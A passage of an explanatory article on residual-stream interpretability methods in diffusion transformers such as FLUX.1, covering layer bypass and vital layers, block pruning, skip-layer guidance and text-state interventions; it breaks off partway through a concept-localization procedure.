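# Residual-stream interpretability methods in diffusion transformers such as Flux

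## What is the residual stream in an image model like Flux?

FLUX.1 is a family of text-to-image models that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. Each model turns random noise into an image that matches a text prompt. Its main network is a transformer, like language models such as GPT. A transformer keeps one running vector for each piece of its input, and each layer adds to these vectors. Together, the vectors make up the residual stream.

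Researchers have learned much of what they know about how language models work by examining or modifying the residual stream. Earlier image generators used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image representation and then enlarges it again, so they had no running state of constant size. Now that image models are transformers too, researchers have applied the same methods to them. How far the methods still apply depends on what the stream contains in an image model and how the model produces a picture from it.

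### From noise to picture

FLUX.1 generates a latent, a compact grid of numbers that is then converted into a picture. A separate network, an autoencoder, compresses pictures into latents and expands latents back into pictures. Each cell of the FLUX.1 latent covers 8 × 8 pixels and holds 16 numbers, so a 1024 × 1024 colour picture shrinks from about 3.1 million numbers to about 262,000. The transformer is the denoiser, which predicts at each generation step how to make a noisy latent cleaner.

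The developers trained it by flow matching. Take the latent of a real picture, x_0, and some random noise of the same size, ε, and mix them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·ε

The mixture x_t is the clean latent x_0 at t = 0 and pure noise ε at t = 1. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) uses this convention, but some accounts, including *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), put noise at t = 0. As t increases, x_t moves in a straight line from the clean latent to noise at a constant velocity, v = ε − x_0. The denoiser receives x_t, t and the prompt, and learns to predict v.

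We can recover the clean latent x_0 from the noisy latent and the velocity, because x_0 = x_t − t·v. Suppose one number in the clean latent is 0.5, the noise there is −1, and t = 0.8. The mixture is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.7, the velocity is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, and the formula gives −0.7 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.5. Generation takes a short step toward this estimate, say from t = 0.8 to t = 0.6, which moves the value from −0.7 to −0.4, and then runs the denoiser again.

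The small steps are necessary because the real denoiser can only estimate v. Near t = 1, the noisy input is consistent with almost any image, and a network trained on squared error does best by predicting an average over the candidates. The clean estimate is therefore blurry early in generation and sharpens later. It is still available at every step, so it is a natural way to see what the model has determined so far.

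### One pass through FLUX.1

Black Forest Labs published code for FLUX.1 but no official documentation of its architecture, so Greenberg reconstructed the architecture from the code.

The model cuts the latent into patches of 2 × 2 cells. Each patch holds 64 numbers, which a linear layer turns into an image token, a vector of 3,072 numbers. A 1024 × 1024 pixel image gives 4,096 tokens, and a 512 × 512 image gives 1,024.

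Two text encoders process the prompt before the first step. T5-XXL, a language model from Google, produces one vector for each of up to 512 text tokens, and a second linear layer converts each vector to 3,072 numbers as well. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, produces one summary vector for the whole prompt. *NanoFLUX* (2026), a study of compressing the model for phones, reports 5 billion parameters for T5, 120 million for CLIP, and about 12 billion for the transformer. Only the T5 vectors enter the residual stream; the CLIP vector reaches the blocks by a separate route, described below.

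The tokens then pass through 57 blocks, numbered here from 0 to 56. Blocks 0 to 18 are double-stream blocks: they keep text and image tokens in separate residual streams and process them with separate weights. (Helbling and colleagues give the number of these as 18, but the other published descriptions agree on 19.) Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, write the work of such a block as the old state plus what the block adds. With h for the state, ℓ for the block number and e for the conditioning vector that comes by the side route:

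h_img(ℓ+1) = h_img(ℓ) + R_img(h_img(ℓ), h_txt(ℓ), e)

h_txt(ℓ+1) = h_txt(ℓ) + R_txt(h_txt(ℓ), h_img(ℓ), e)

R stands for everything the block computes, which is attention followed by a feed-forward network. The block adds to each stream separately, but what it adds to each one depends on both.

From block 19 on, the model uses single-stream blocks, which process text and image tokens as one sequence with one set of weights. The update still has the form h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + R(h(ℓ), e), but attention and the feed-forward network now run in parallel on the same input. Sharing weights makes these blocks much smaller. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives 141 million parameters for a single-stream block and 340 million for a double-stream one. The first 19 blocks therefore hold more than half of the transformer's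 parameters, and skipping one of them removes more than twice as many parameters as skipping a later block.

After block 56, the model discards the text tokens, so they can affect the output only through information already passed to the image tokens. An output head normalises each image token and maps its 3,072 numbers to 64 numbers, which are the predicted velocity for that patch. After the last denoising step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels.

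Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) point out in *DifFRACT* that, at a fixed denoising step, the residual stream at any depth equals the input plus the contributions of all earlier sublayers. This attracts researchers who want to assign credit to parts of the model, because they can ask where each term in the sum came from and what would happen without it. However, the terms are not independent, since each sublayer computes its contribution from the sum so far.

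### Joint attention and adaptive normalisation

Tokens exchange information through attention. The block computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares every query with every key, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and gives each token the weighted average of the values. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own small queries, keys and values. *comfy config*, a configuration file for a model of the Flux class with the same 19 and 38 blocks, lists 24 heads per block, or 1,368 in total.

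In U-Net generators, and in some transformers such as PixArt, text reaches the image through cross-attention, where image tokens supply the queries and text tokens supply the keys and values. This does not change the text vectors. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 instead use joint attention, which processes image and text tokens in one operation. Shin and colleagues divide the attention weights into four parts by the direction of information flow: image to image, text to image, image to text, and text to text. They found that the image-to-image part captures spatial layout, much as self-attention does in a U-Net. In the text-to-text part, tokens mostly attend to themselves.

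The image-to-text part, which has no counterpart in a U-Net, changes the text states as the picture takes shape. The vector at the position of the word "dog" starts out as T5's encoding of that word in its sentence. Some blocks later, it also contains information about the dog in this particular image, so it should not be read as a representation of the prompt alone.

The side route is adaptive normalisation. The model adds together an embedding of the time t and an embedding of the CLIP summary to obtain the conditioning vector e. From e each block computes scales γ, shifts β and gates α, one value per coordinate of the stream. If F is the attention or feed-forward part, the update in a double-stream block is

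h ← h + α ⊙ F((1 + γ) ⊙ LN(h) + β)

where LN brings the vector to mean 0 and variance 1, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Suppose F yields 2 at some coordinate. With a gate of 0.1 the block adds 0.2 there, and with a gate of 0.6 it adds 1.2. The gates are the same for all tokens of a stream but differ between denoising steps, so a block can be nearly silent at one step and influential at another, with identical weights. A prompt can also affect every block through e without leaving any trace in the text tokens.

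### Variants and successors

Researchers work mainly with two versions of FLUX.1 whose weights are public, dev and schnell. Both share the architecture above, and both learned from a stronger version, pro, that Black Forest Labs offers only as a paid service. Dev was trained with guidance distillation. Ordinary guidance runs the denoiser with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Dev imitates the result in one run and includes the guidance strength in e. Schnell learned to imitate pro in fewer steps, and *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) lists it as a model for one to four steps. Konovalova and colleagues run dev for 28 steps and schnell for 4, so a picture takes 1,596 block computations with dev and 228 with schnell. Experiments on schnell therefore need less computation, and they leave fewer later steps in which the model could undo or amplify an intervention.

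FLUX.2 changed both the text encoder and the arrangement of blocks. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter dev model that couples a transformer to a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model. Hugging Face's *Flux2* documentation calls the architecture entirely new. It takes prompt vectors from three intermediate layers of one text encoder instead of the final outputs of T5 and CLIP. Modular's default configuration for FLUX.2 has only 8 double-stream blocks, followed by 48 single-stream blocks. For the smaller klein 4B version, mlx-community's *FLUX.2-klein-4B-bf16* lists 5 double-stream and 20 single-stream blocks.

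| Model | Double-stream blocks | Single-stream blocks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 19 | 38 | Greenberg |
| FLUX.2, default configuration | 8 | 48 | Modular |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | 5 | 20 | mlx-community |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 24 | 0 | Shin and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 38 | 0 | Shin and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 24, of which 13 have an extra image-only attention | 0 | Mazur and colleagues |

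The original 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen-Image has 60 double-stream blocks and no single-stream blocks, while Hugging Face's *Releases* describes Krea 2 as a single-stream design. Flux also has newer versions. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) presents a model that learns from images, video and audio together, and the company's *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) presents a related open-weight model with 5.6 billion parameters. Its *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) presents the December 2026 version. Interpretability researchers have still studied FLUX.1 the most, but a finding about block 18 of FLUX.1, its last double-stream block, has no obvious equivalent in a model that switches to a single stream after block 7.

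### Four methods from language models

The methods arose in language models such as the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 48 blocks and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers per token. At the end, one matrix converts the final state into 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each item in the vocabulary. The item with the highest score is the most likely next token.

Layer ablation, called layer bypass in image models, removes a block and measures how much the model's predictions change. The experimenter replaces h + R(h) with h, so the next block receives the state unchanged. The residual connection makes this possible, because in a plain chain of layers the next layer would receive no input. A large effect may mean that the block computes something important, or only that later blocks cannot handle states unlike those in training.

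The logit lens decodes the residual stream before the final layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, which applies GPT-2's output matrix to the states after intermediate blocks as if each were the last. Decoding the early layers produced nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right grammatical type. By the middle of the network, the eventual answer was usually among the leading candidates, and later layers refined their order. Sometimes the correct prediction emerged only in the last layers, even when the text was repeating an earlier sentence, as in an example containing the word "plasma". A later variant, the tuned lens, trains a small translator for each layer. The image counterpart, the depth lens, has to decode a state into a picture.

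Head attribution estimates how much each attention head contributes to an output. Each head adds a vector to the stream, and once the final normalisation is held fixed, a token's score is a linear function of the stream. The score is therefore a sum of separate contributions. For example, a score of 5 might consist of 1 from the input embedding, 3 from one head, −1 from another and 2 from the feed-forward networks. This sum counts only direct contributions, so it misses what a head contributes by supplying information to later heads. Experimenters therefore also switch heads off, or replace a head's output with its output from a different prompt, and observe the result.

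Additive steering changes the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the weights. The experimenter picks a direction v that represents some property and adds it to the state, h ← h + α·v, where α sets the strength and a negative α weakens the property. Konovalova and colleagues list the usual ways of finding v in language models. The simplest is to run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in the property and take the mean difference between the states. Others use principal component analysis or gradient descent.

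### What the methods take for granted

These methods assume that blocks add to a single running state, and that a direction in that state means roughly the same thing at different depths. The second assumption could fail. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical network that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates its vectors at every layer. No information would be lost, but the logit lens would return gibberish. The post gives two reasons why trained transformers tend to avoid this. Residual connections make it easy to leave the state unchanged, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Even so, the input tokens in GPT-2 become largely unreadable after the first block, a jump that the post's explanation does not predict.

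People who hope to oversee AI systems by reading their internals have reason to care whether such methods transfer between architectures. Developers change architectures often, and a method that fails unnoticed on a new design could give false reassurance.

Intermediate states can be harder to interpret in a denoiser like FLUX.1 than in GPT-2, partly because the output is continuous. GPT-2's stream ends in scores for words, which are easy to judge, whereas FLUX.1's ends in a velocity, ε − x_0, that mixes the noise with the picture. To see an image, the experimenter has to compute the clean estimate and pass it through a decoder that was trained on latents of real pictures and may give odd results on others. If an intermediate state decodes into a blur, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that the output head does not pick up.

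The model also makes many passes, one per denoising step. Each step has its own residual stream, and only the latent carries over to the next. Altering block 10 at the first step therefore changes the latent that all 57 blocks process at the second, so the finished picture mixes the direct effect of the change with the model's later responses to it. The kind of input a block receives also changes between steps. When Mazur and colleagues trained small networks to imitate the feed-forward parts of FLUX.1 schnell, those for the text stream made twice the error, or needed several times as many active features, unless they received the time t as an extra input. In *Token Pruning for In-Context Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied editing models from the Flux and Qwen families, which take a reference picture as additional tokens. They found that attention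 to the reference was concentrated in a few layers and declined as generation went on.

Flux has two kinds of token, text and image. Through block 18, each kind has its own stream and weights, so a direction in one stream need not mean the same thing in the other. From block 19 on, the same matrices process both. Each state crosses this boundary unchanged, so training should push the earlier blocks towards coordinates that the later ones can use, but only measurement can confirm this. The prompt also reaches the model through the CLIP summary, which sets the scales and gates of all 57 blocks, so removing "dog" from every text token still leaves it in that summary.

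## What happens to the picture when a layer is skipped?

Layer bypass is the easiest of the four methods to run on FLUX.1. The experimenter skips one block, regenerates the picture from the same noise and prompt, and compares it with the original. In *Stable Flow*, Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) did this for every block of FLUX.1-dev to build an image editor. Editing methods for U-Nets copy information from a source picture into chosen layers, and researchers know roughly which U-Net layers determine shapes and which determine fine detail. FLUX.1 keeps the image at the same resolution in every block, so its design doesn't indicate where to copy. The team therefore looked for the blocks whose removal changes the picture most, and called them vital layers.

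### Fifty-seven bypasses

The experiment used 64 prompts written by ChatGPT, each describing one main object in some setting, and 64 random seeds. A seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt and seed always give the same picture. The complete model generated 64 reference pictures, using 15 denoising steps and a guidance strength of 3.5. Each of the 57 blocks, numbered 0 to 56, was then bypassed in turn and all 64 pictures generated again, which gave 3,648 altered pictures. Each bypass applied to all 15 steps.

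To compare each altered picture with its reference, they used DINOv2, a vision network from Meta that turns a picture into a list of features. Pictures with similar content get similar features. Avrahami and colleagues define the vitality of block ℓ as

vitality(ℓ) = 1 − (1/k) · Σ d(M_full(s, p), M_−ℓ(s, p))

The sum runs over the k = 64 pairs of seed s and prompt p. M_full is the picture from the complete model, M_−ℓ is the picture without block ℓ, and d is the similarity between them, not the distance. If the average similarity is 0.85, the vitality is 0.15. A block counts as vital when its vitality reaches a threshold τ, but the paper gives no value for τ. Ten blocks were classed as vital. The lists for other similarity measures also have exactly ten entries, so the rule in practice seems to have been to take the top ten.

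The ten vital blocks are 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. Half of them are double-stream blocks, although only a third of all blocks are. They sit at the start of the network, just before the two streams merge, near the middle, and at the end, so depth alone does not predict whether a block is vital.

The type of damage also depends on which layer is skipped. Without block 0, the model produces only noise. Without block 18, it produces a clean picture, but the layout changes and the main object becomes a different individual. Without block 56, the scene stays the same, but textures and small details change. Skipping block 5 or block 52, neither of which is vital, makes only a minor difference.

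The vital blocks vary widely in vitality. For the first few blocks the similarity approached zero, and the team left them off the plot so that the others would be readable. The scale for the remaining blocks starts at about 0.8. Vitality is therefore close to 1 for the first few blocks and roughly 0.2 or less for the rest, including block 18. Most of the vital blocks differ from the non-vital ones only in degree, and the cut-off could reasonably have come a few places earlier or later.

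Avrahami and colleagues repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and found that four of its 24 blocks were vital (0, 7, 8 and 9). Skipping block 0 again gave noise, and skipping any of the other three severely distorted the image. Skipping block 1 or 21 made a modest difference. Both models unsurprisingly need block 0, where text and image tokens first exchange information, but the patterns otherwise have little in common. FLUX.1-dev has vital blocks at the very end and Stable Diffusion 3 has none there, so a list of vital blocks for one model can't be reused for another.

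### How stable is the list?

A similarity measure built on one vision network could be biased towards the features that network detects. The team therefore ranked the blocks again with three other measures: DINOv1, the predecessor of DINOv2; CLIP, which also supplies FLUX.1's prompt summary; and LPIPS, which compares pictures using the internal features of an image-recognition network.

| Measure | Ten most vital blocks of FLUX.1-dev, most vital first |
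|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 1, 0, 2, 18, 53, 28, 54, 17, 56, 25 |
| DINOv1 | 1, 0, 2, 18, 53, 56, 54, 25, 28, 17 |
| CLIP | 2, 0, 1, 18, 53, 56, 54, 4, 17, 3 |
| LPIPS | 0, 1, 2, 18, 17, 56, 53, 54, 6, 4 |

Eight blocks appear in every row: 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 53, 54 and 56. Blocks 25 and 28 appear only with the two DINO networks, which are closely related. With CLIP, blocks 3 and 4 replace them, and with LPIPS, blocks 4 and 6 do. So the evidence for any vital block in the middle of the network depends on the choice of measure. Edits made with the different sets of blocks looked nearly the same.

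The results also vary between prompts. Avrahami and colleagues list the spread of the similarity scores for each block, labelled as variances, though the size of the figures fits standard deviations better. The spread is 0.146 for block 18 and almost as high, 0.135, for block 6, which is not vital under DINOv2, so bypassing block 6 must change some pictures a good deal and others hardly at all. If these are standard deviations, the average for block 17 has a standard error of about 0.116/√64, or 0.015. Blocks whose averages differ by less than that could rank in a different order with another set of prompts.

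Avrahami and colleagues also tested how much of the vital set the editor needs. It can do without about two of the ten blocks, but with fewer than eight it begins to alter people's identities and backgrounds. This result rests on judging a handful of example edits by eye. In November 2024, they wrote that removing 80% of the set makes a negligible difference and that removing more brings unwanted changes, which would mean two blocks are enough. The 2025 supplement corrects the number to 20%. The figure accompanying the 2024 text supports the correction. Its columns are marked 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, which make sense only as the share of the set still in use. If removing 80% were harmless, none of the columns would show the unwanted changes.

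### Copying a source picture into the vital blocks

The editor itself needs no training. Suppose the source picture shows a man and the user wants him to hold an avocado.

1. The model generates two pictures side by side from the same noise, one with the original prompt and one with the new prompt.
2. In every non-vital block, the two runs proceed separately.
3. In every vital block, the edited run gives up the attention keys and values of its own image tokens and takes those of the source run.
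4. The edited run keeps its own queries, and its text tokens keep the keys and values of the new prompt.

In a vital block, the image tokens of the edited run can then attend to both the source picture and the new prompt. Because the attention weights must sum to 1 across both, more attention to one leaves less for the other at each place in the image. Avrahami and colleagues looked at two points in the avocado example. In the vital blocks, a point that should stay the same attended mostly to the source image, while a point where the avocado belonged attended more to the word "avocado". In non-vital blocks, both points attended mostly to the image. This would explain why copying into vital blocks leaves room for the edit, but the evidence is a single example.

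The numerical test used 3,200 editing tasks, which included changing a pose, adding an object, replacing an object and changing the scene. The source pictures were photographs of people and animals from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The results were given three CLIP scores. Text similarity compares the edited picture with the new prompt, and image similarity compares it with the source. The directional score compares the change in the picture with the change in the prompt, so an unaltered copy of the source scores about zero.

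| Where the source features go | Text similarity | Image similarity | Directional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital blocks | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| The same number of non-vital blocks | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| All blocks | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Copying into all blocks reproduces the source image regardless of the prompt. Copying into non-vital blocks matches the prompt slightly better than copying into vital blocks, but loses much of the source image. Copying into vital blocks gives the best directional score. The first two rows use the same number of blocks, so the difference between them must come from which blocks were chosen.

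A weakness of the comparison is that it uses only one selection from the 47 non-vital blocks, and Avrahami and colleagues do not name the blocks they picked. If most of them came from one part of the network, the result would reflect the role of that part more than vitality. Scores for many randomly drawn sets would resolve this.

Block 2 ranks third in vitality under DINOv2, yet the team found that they could drop it from the editing set. High vitality evidently also doesn't guarantee that a block is needed for editing. This makes sense because bypassing a block removes everything it does, including its feed-forward part and its effect on the text tokens, whereas the editor changes only the image keys and values that the block's attention uses.

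Real photographs need an extra step, because no seed exists for them. The usual approach is inversion, which runs the generation backwards from the clean latent to find noise that would lead to it. Each backward step assumes that the velocity barely changes between neighbouring points. In FLUX.1-dev this failed badly, even with 1,000 steps. The remedy was to multiply the clean latent by 1.15 before inverting it, which the paper calls latent nudging. Without it, image similarity fell to 0.62 and the directional score to 0.05, a bigger loss than from choosing the wrong blocks. The editor's success is therefore only partly due to vital layers.

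A user study compared the editor with five other methods, one at a time. Participants preferred the editor's results overall in 60% to 74% of the comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Only one of the five, SDEdit, ran on FLUX.1-dev, so the table above is better evidence about the blocks. When prompted to turn a photo of a boy into an oil painting, the editor mainly smoothed the image. It could not move a cat across the frame, and when prompted for a new background, it left parts of the old road visible. Source features in the vital blocks seem to carry style and position along with identity, and the user cannot choose to keep only one of these.

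### What the damage means

Bypassing a block tests whether the unmodified network depends on it. If skipping block 0 ruins the picture, the network depends on block 0, but this does not show that block 0 contains the picture's meaning.

Skipping a block can do little damage even when the block is important, because another block may duplicate its effect. Suppose a dog appears in the picture whenever the blocks' total contribution to some feature exceeds 1, and two blocks each contribute 1.5. If either one is skipped, the other still contributes enough to produce the dog, so both look unimportant, even though the dog disappears when both are skipped. Finding such pairs would require skipping blocks two at a time, and 57 blocks make 1,596 pairs. At 64 pictures per pair, that is about 102,000 pictures, and groups of three or more would still be untested.

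Bypassing a block at every step doesn't show when the block matters. The block might matter only in the first few steps, while the layout is forming, or only in the last few. Bypassing it might also do modest damage at each step that adds up over 15 steps, or later steps might repair part of the damage. Bypassing the block during a limited range of steps would distinguish these cases.

Some of the damage may also occur only because later blocks receive states unlike those in training. One possible cause is the length of the vectors. Suppose a block normally increases the length of a token's vector from 10 to 100, and a later block then adds a vector of length 5. The added vector is normally a twentieth as long as the one it is added to, but it is half as long if the first block is skipped, so it can change the token's direction far more than it did in training. This may happen when block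 18 is skipped, because the text vectors abruptly become longer there.

A fairer test would replace the block with something simple, such as its average output or a trained linear layer. If the picture then survives, the block was needed for a shift or a change of scale, and its more elaborate computation mattered less. Avrahami and colleagues did not run this control. FastFLUX, a compression method, does something close to it. *Importance-Aware Low-Rank Distillation of Diffusion Transformers* (Zavadski, Heid and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as replacing the computation inside selected blocks with small linear layers, keeping the shortcut around each block, and retraining locally.

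### Removing blocks for good

Engineers who want smaller and faster models also test the vital-layer list when they look for blocks to remove. An early example is *Flux.1 Lite* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter model that the Spanish image company Freepik distilled from FLUX.1-dev by training the smaller network to imitate the larger one. It runs 23% faster than FLUX.1-dev and needs 7 GB less memory. To choose what to cut, the team measured how much each block's output differs from its input, and also skipped blocks one at a time. Skipping an early double-stream block or a late single-stream block noticeably hurt the result, but skipping any single block in between made no significant difference to image quality.

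This need not contradict *Stable Flow*, where blocks 17, 18, 25 and 28 all lie in between and are all vital, because the two teams measured different things. Freepik judged whether the picture was still good, while the vitality score depends on how similar the picture is to the original. Without block 18, the model draws a different individual in a different layout, which is a large change but not necessarily a worse picture.

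When Zavadski and colleagues weakened single blocks of FLUX.1-dev, some pictures changed in pose or appearance without losing quality. Measures that compare pictures pair by pair counted these changes as damage, so the researchers used CMMD, which compares the features of two whole sets of pictures. A set of good dog pictures scores well on CMMD even if the dogs differ from the originals. This makes CMMD the right choice for compression, but a pairwise measure may be better for interpretability, because a block that determines which of many acceptable dogs appears is worth knowing about. Neither measures whether the picture still matches the prompt, which a claim about meaning would require.

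The same team also tested a gentler change, which was to compress a block instead of removing it. A block mostly multiplies vectors by large matrices, and singular value decomposition can replace each matrix with the product of two thin ones that keeps only its strongest directions. A 3,072 × 3,072 matrix has about 9.4 million entries. Keeping 614 directions takes 614 × (3,072 + 3,072), or about 3.8 million, which is 40% of the original. They compressed one block at a time to this proportion, generated 1,000 pictures, and used CMMD to measure the damage. They found that compression preserves the network's abilities much better than removing blocks altogether.

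A block that the network cannot do without may still work with well under half of its parameters. Vitality measures the effect of removing a whole block, and partial damage can have a far milder effect. Zavadski and colleagues conclude that the redundancy in FLUX.1-dev is spread through the matrices of the whole network rather than concentrated in a few disposable blocks. Even without retraining, they could remove up to about 30% of the parameters with only minor losses. After retraining, a version with 68% of the parameters performed almost as well as the original on three benchmarks.

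Other teams have successfully removed whole blocks, but only by retraining the remaining ones. *Pluggable Pruning with Contiguous Layer Distillation for Diffusion Transformers* (2025) describes cutting runs of neighbouring blocks. The method removed a further 1.5 billion parameters from Flux.1 Lite and lowered average performance by 0.07%. It also worked on Qwen-Image. Like *Stable Flow*, the paper reports that importance does not simply decline with depth. The *NanoFLUX* team started with a version of FLUX.1 schnell that it had already shrunk to 3 billion parameters. It found a long run of single-stream blocks with very similar states and averaged the weights of 15 of them into a single block. The result performed comparably to schnell, and merging worked better than deleting. The team numbers the run from 7 to 22. If it counts single-stream blocks from zero, the run corresponds to blocks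 26 to 41 of the full model and includes the counterpart of block 28, which is vital under DINOv2.

Retraining changes which blocks a network can do without. Earlier methods removed the blocks whose absence raised the error least. *TinyFusion* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead searches for the set of blocks whose removal does the least harm after retraining, and it simulates that retraining during the search. On DiT-XL, an earlier diffusion transformer, it doubled the speed with less than 7% as much training as the original model required, and it outperformed methods that rank blocks by importance or by immediate error. Vitality ranks blocks by immediate damage, so it does not reliably identify the blocks that a network could learn to do without.

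### Skipping layers to improve the picture

Damage from a bypass has a use of its own. Ordinary guidance exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. Skip-layer guidance also exaggerates the difference between the complete model and the same model with some blocks missing. *Spatiotemporal Skip Guidance for Enhanced Video Diffusion Sampling* (2025) applies the idea to video, and its supplement, *Spatiotemporal Skip Guidance* (2025), gives the rule. With one kind of skip it reads

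ṽ = v + w · (v − v_skip)

where v is the complete model's prediction, v_skip is the prediction with blocks missing, and w sets the strength. If v is 2.0 at some coordinate, v_skip is 1.5 and w is 2.8, the result is 2.0 + 2.8 × 0.5 = 3.4. The sampler moves away from whatever the damaged model would have done.

Stability AI offers skip layer guidance (SLG) for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. *Add Example Workflow for SLG Guidance* (Dango233, 2024) added an example to the model's official repository on 29 October 2024. According to the code in *skip layer guidance*, part of Hugging Face's Diffusers library, the model with layers skipped serves as a worse version of the original to steer away from. The code's defaults follow Stability AI's recommended strength of 2.8, applied only from 1% to 20% of the way through generation. In ComfyUI, a program for assembling image-generation workflows, the stated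 purpose is to improve structural detail, which fits the early timing because the layout forms in the first steps.

ComfyUI skips blocks 7, 8 and 9 by default. These are the vital blocks of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium except block 0, and the example workflow appeared three weeks before the first version of *Stable Flow*. The workflow's model is a close relative of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so the match is some support for the idea that structure depends heavily on these blocks. It also makes sense that the default doesn't skip block 0. The model with skipped blocks has to produce a recognisable but worse version of the same picture, so that the difference between the two predictions points towards better structure. Without block 0 it produces noise, and moving away from noise gives the sampler little information about how a badly drawn hand should look.

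## Do a few layers control what the picture means?

The vital-layer experiment supports the claim that FLUX.1 needs some blocks to form an image. It can't show whether some blocks determine the picture's meaning (which objects appear, in what colours, style and arrangement), because the vitality score measures any change in the picture.

Researchers nevertheless use the list of vital blocks to decide where to look for useful information. *DiFuse* (2026), which looks for states inside FLUX.1-dev that help with spatial reasoning, takes its candidate blocks (17, 18, 28 and 53) from the ten on the list. To test whether a few blocks control what the picture means, an experimenter has to change what a block receives about a concept and check whether that concept disappears while the rest of the picture stays intact.

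### Removing, zeroing and doubling

In *TexTailor*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three interventions on FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image. They collected 633 prompts that specify a colour, a shape or a spatial relation. For each block in turn, they removed the block, set its text states to zero, or doubled them. With five seeds per prompt, that comes to about 544,000 pictures for FLUX.1-dev alone. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answered yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as whether the chair is above the ice cream cone. DINOv2 and CLIP scores measured how much each picture differed from the original.

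Removing one of blocks 0 to 5, or one of the late blocks, did the most harm. Removing a middle block usually did little, and removing blocks 30, 40 and 50 together sped up FLUX.1-dev with only a small loss of quality. Block 18 of FLUX.1-dev and block 35 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large stood out for the drop in quality when they were removed. The paper suggests that such a drop may mark the boundary between double-stream and single-stream blocks. That fits block 18, but it can't explain block 35 because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has no single-stream blocks.

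Setting the text states to zero did more damage than removing the block, especially in blocks 0 to 20. In FLUX.1-dev, zeroing them did the most damage in the double-stream blocks. Zeroing them in late blocks hardly affected the CLIP score, and *TexTailor* concludes that early blocks establish the main content and late blocks refine details. Qwen-Image was more robust, and only its first and last few blocks mattered much.

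However, the comparison with removal is uneven because zeroing erases more information. After a bypass, the next block still receives the prompt, whereas zeroing erases the prompt and everything that earlier blocks wrote into it. If the zeros stay in the residual stream, zeroing at block 5 leaves 51 later blocks without the text, while zeroing at block 50 leaves only six without it. Early blocks would then look more important even if every block used the prompt equally.

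Setting the text vectors to zero doesn't remove their influence either. Normalisation leaves a zero vector at zero, and the adaptive shift β then gives every text token the same non-zero input. FLUX.1 also gives all text tokens the same position, so their keys and values become identical. The image tokens still attend to them, but now receive up to 512 copies of one meaningless vector, which the model probably wasn't trained on.

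The team chose evenly spaced blocks from the range where doubling the text states improved all three attributes: 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22 in FLUX.1-dev, and 3, 9, 15 and 21 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It then multiplied the text states in those blocks by 1.5 and ran GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. The score rose from 66.42% to 71.63% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 65.38% to 68.26% for FLUX.1-dev. Most of the improvement came from tasks that involved positioning objects or showing two objects together, while counting hardly improved.

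A control experiment with other blocks of FLUX.1-dev shows how much the scores depend on the choice of blocks. The scores come from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark whose prompts combine several requirements.

| Blocks with strengthened text | Colour | Shape | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.491 | 0.294 |
| Five random blocks | 0.762 | 0.507 | 0.312 |
| The five chosen blocks | 0.780 | 0.548 | 0.328 |
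| All 57 blocks | 0.236 | 0.274 | 0.050 |

Five random blocks gave 63% of the gain in colour, 53% of the gain in spatial relations and 29% of the gain in shape. The chosen blocks work better, but many others can produce part of the gain. The team spaced the chosen blocks evenly across a range, so there is no evidence that block 12, for example, matters more than block 13.

The factor also probably does not make the text "louder". If it multiplies the state that enters a block, the normalisation at the start of the block cancels the factor, because LN(2h) = LN(h). The scaling does reduce the effect of later additions, because the same addition changes the direction of a longer vector less. The benefit may therefore come from protecting the text states from later changes, in which case it would be weak evidence about where the model turns text into picture content.

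### Swapping the prompt in selected blocks

A gentler way to remove a concept from a block is to give the block a similar prompt without that concept. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) does this for six kinds of knowledge: artistic styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals, and unsafe content such as nudity or blood. It studies FLUX.1 and two transformers with ordinary cross-attention, PixArt-α and SANA.

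Their procedure ranks the blocks separately for each concept, for example Batman.

1. They write prompts that contain the concept, such as "the Batman walking through a desert", and neutral versions, such as "a character walking through a desert".
2. They generate pictures from the Batman prompts and measure how much the tokens for "the Batman" contribute to the image tokens in each block.
3. They average the result over image tokens, prompts and seeds, and select the K blocks with the highest scores.
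4. They run the model on both prompts. In the K selected blocks, they overwrite the text states of the Batman run with those of the neutral run.
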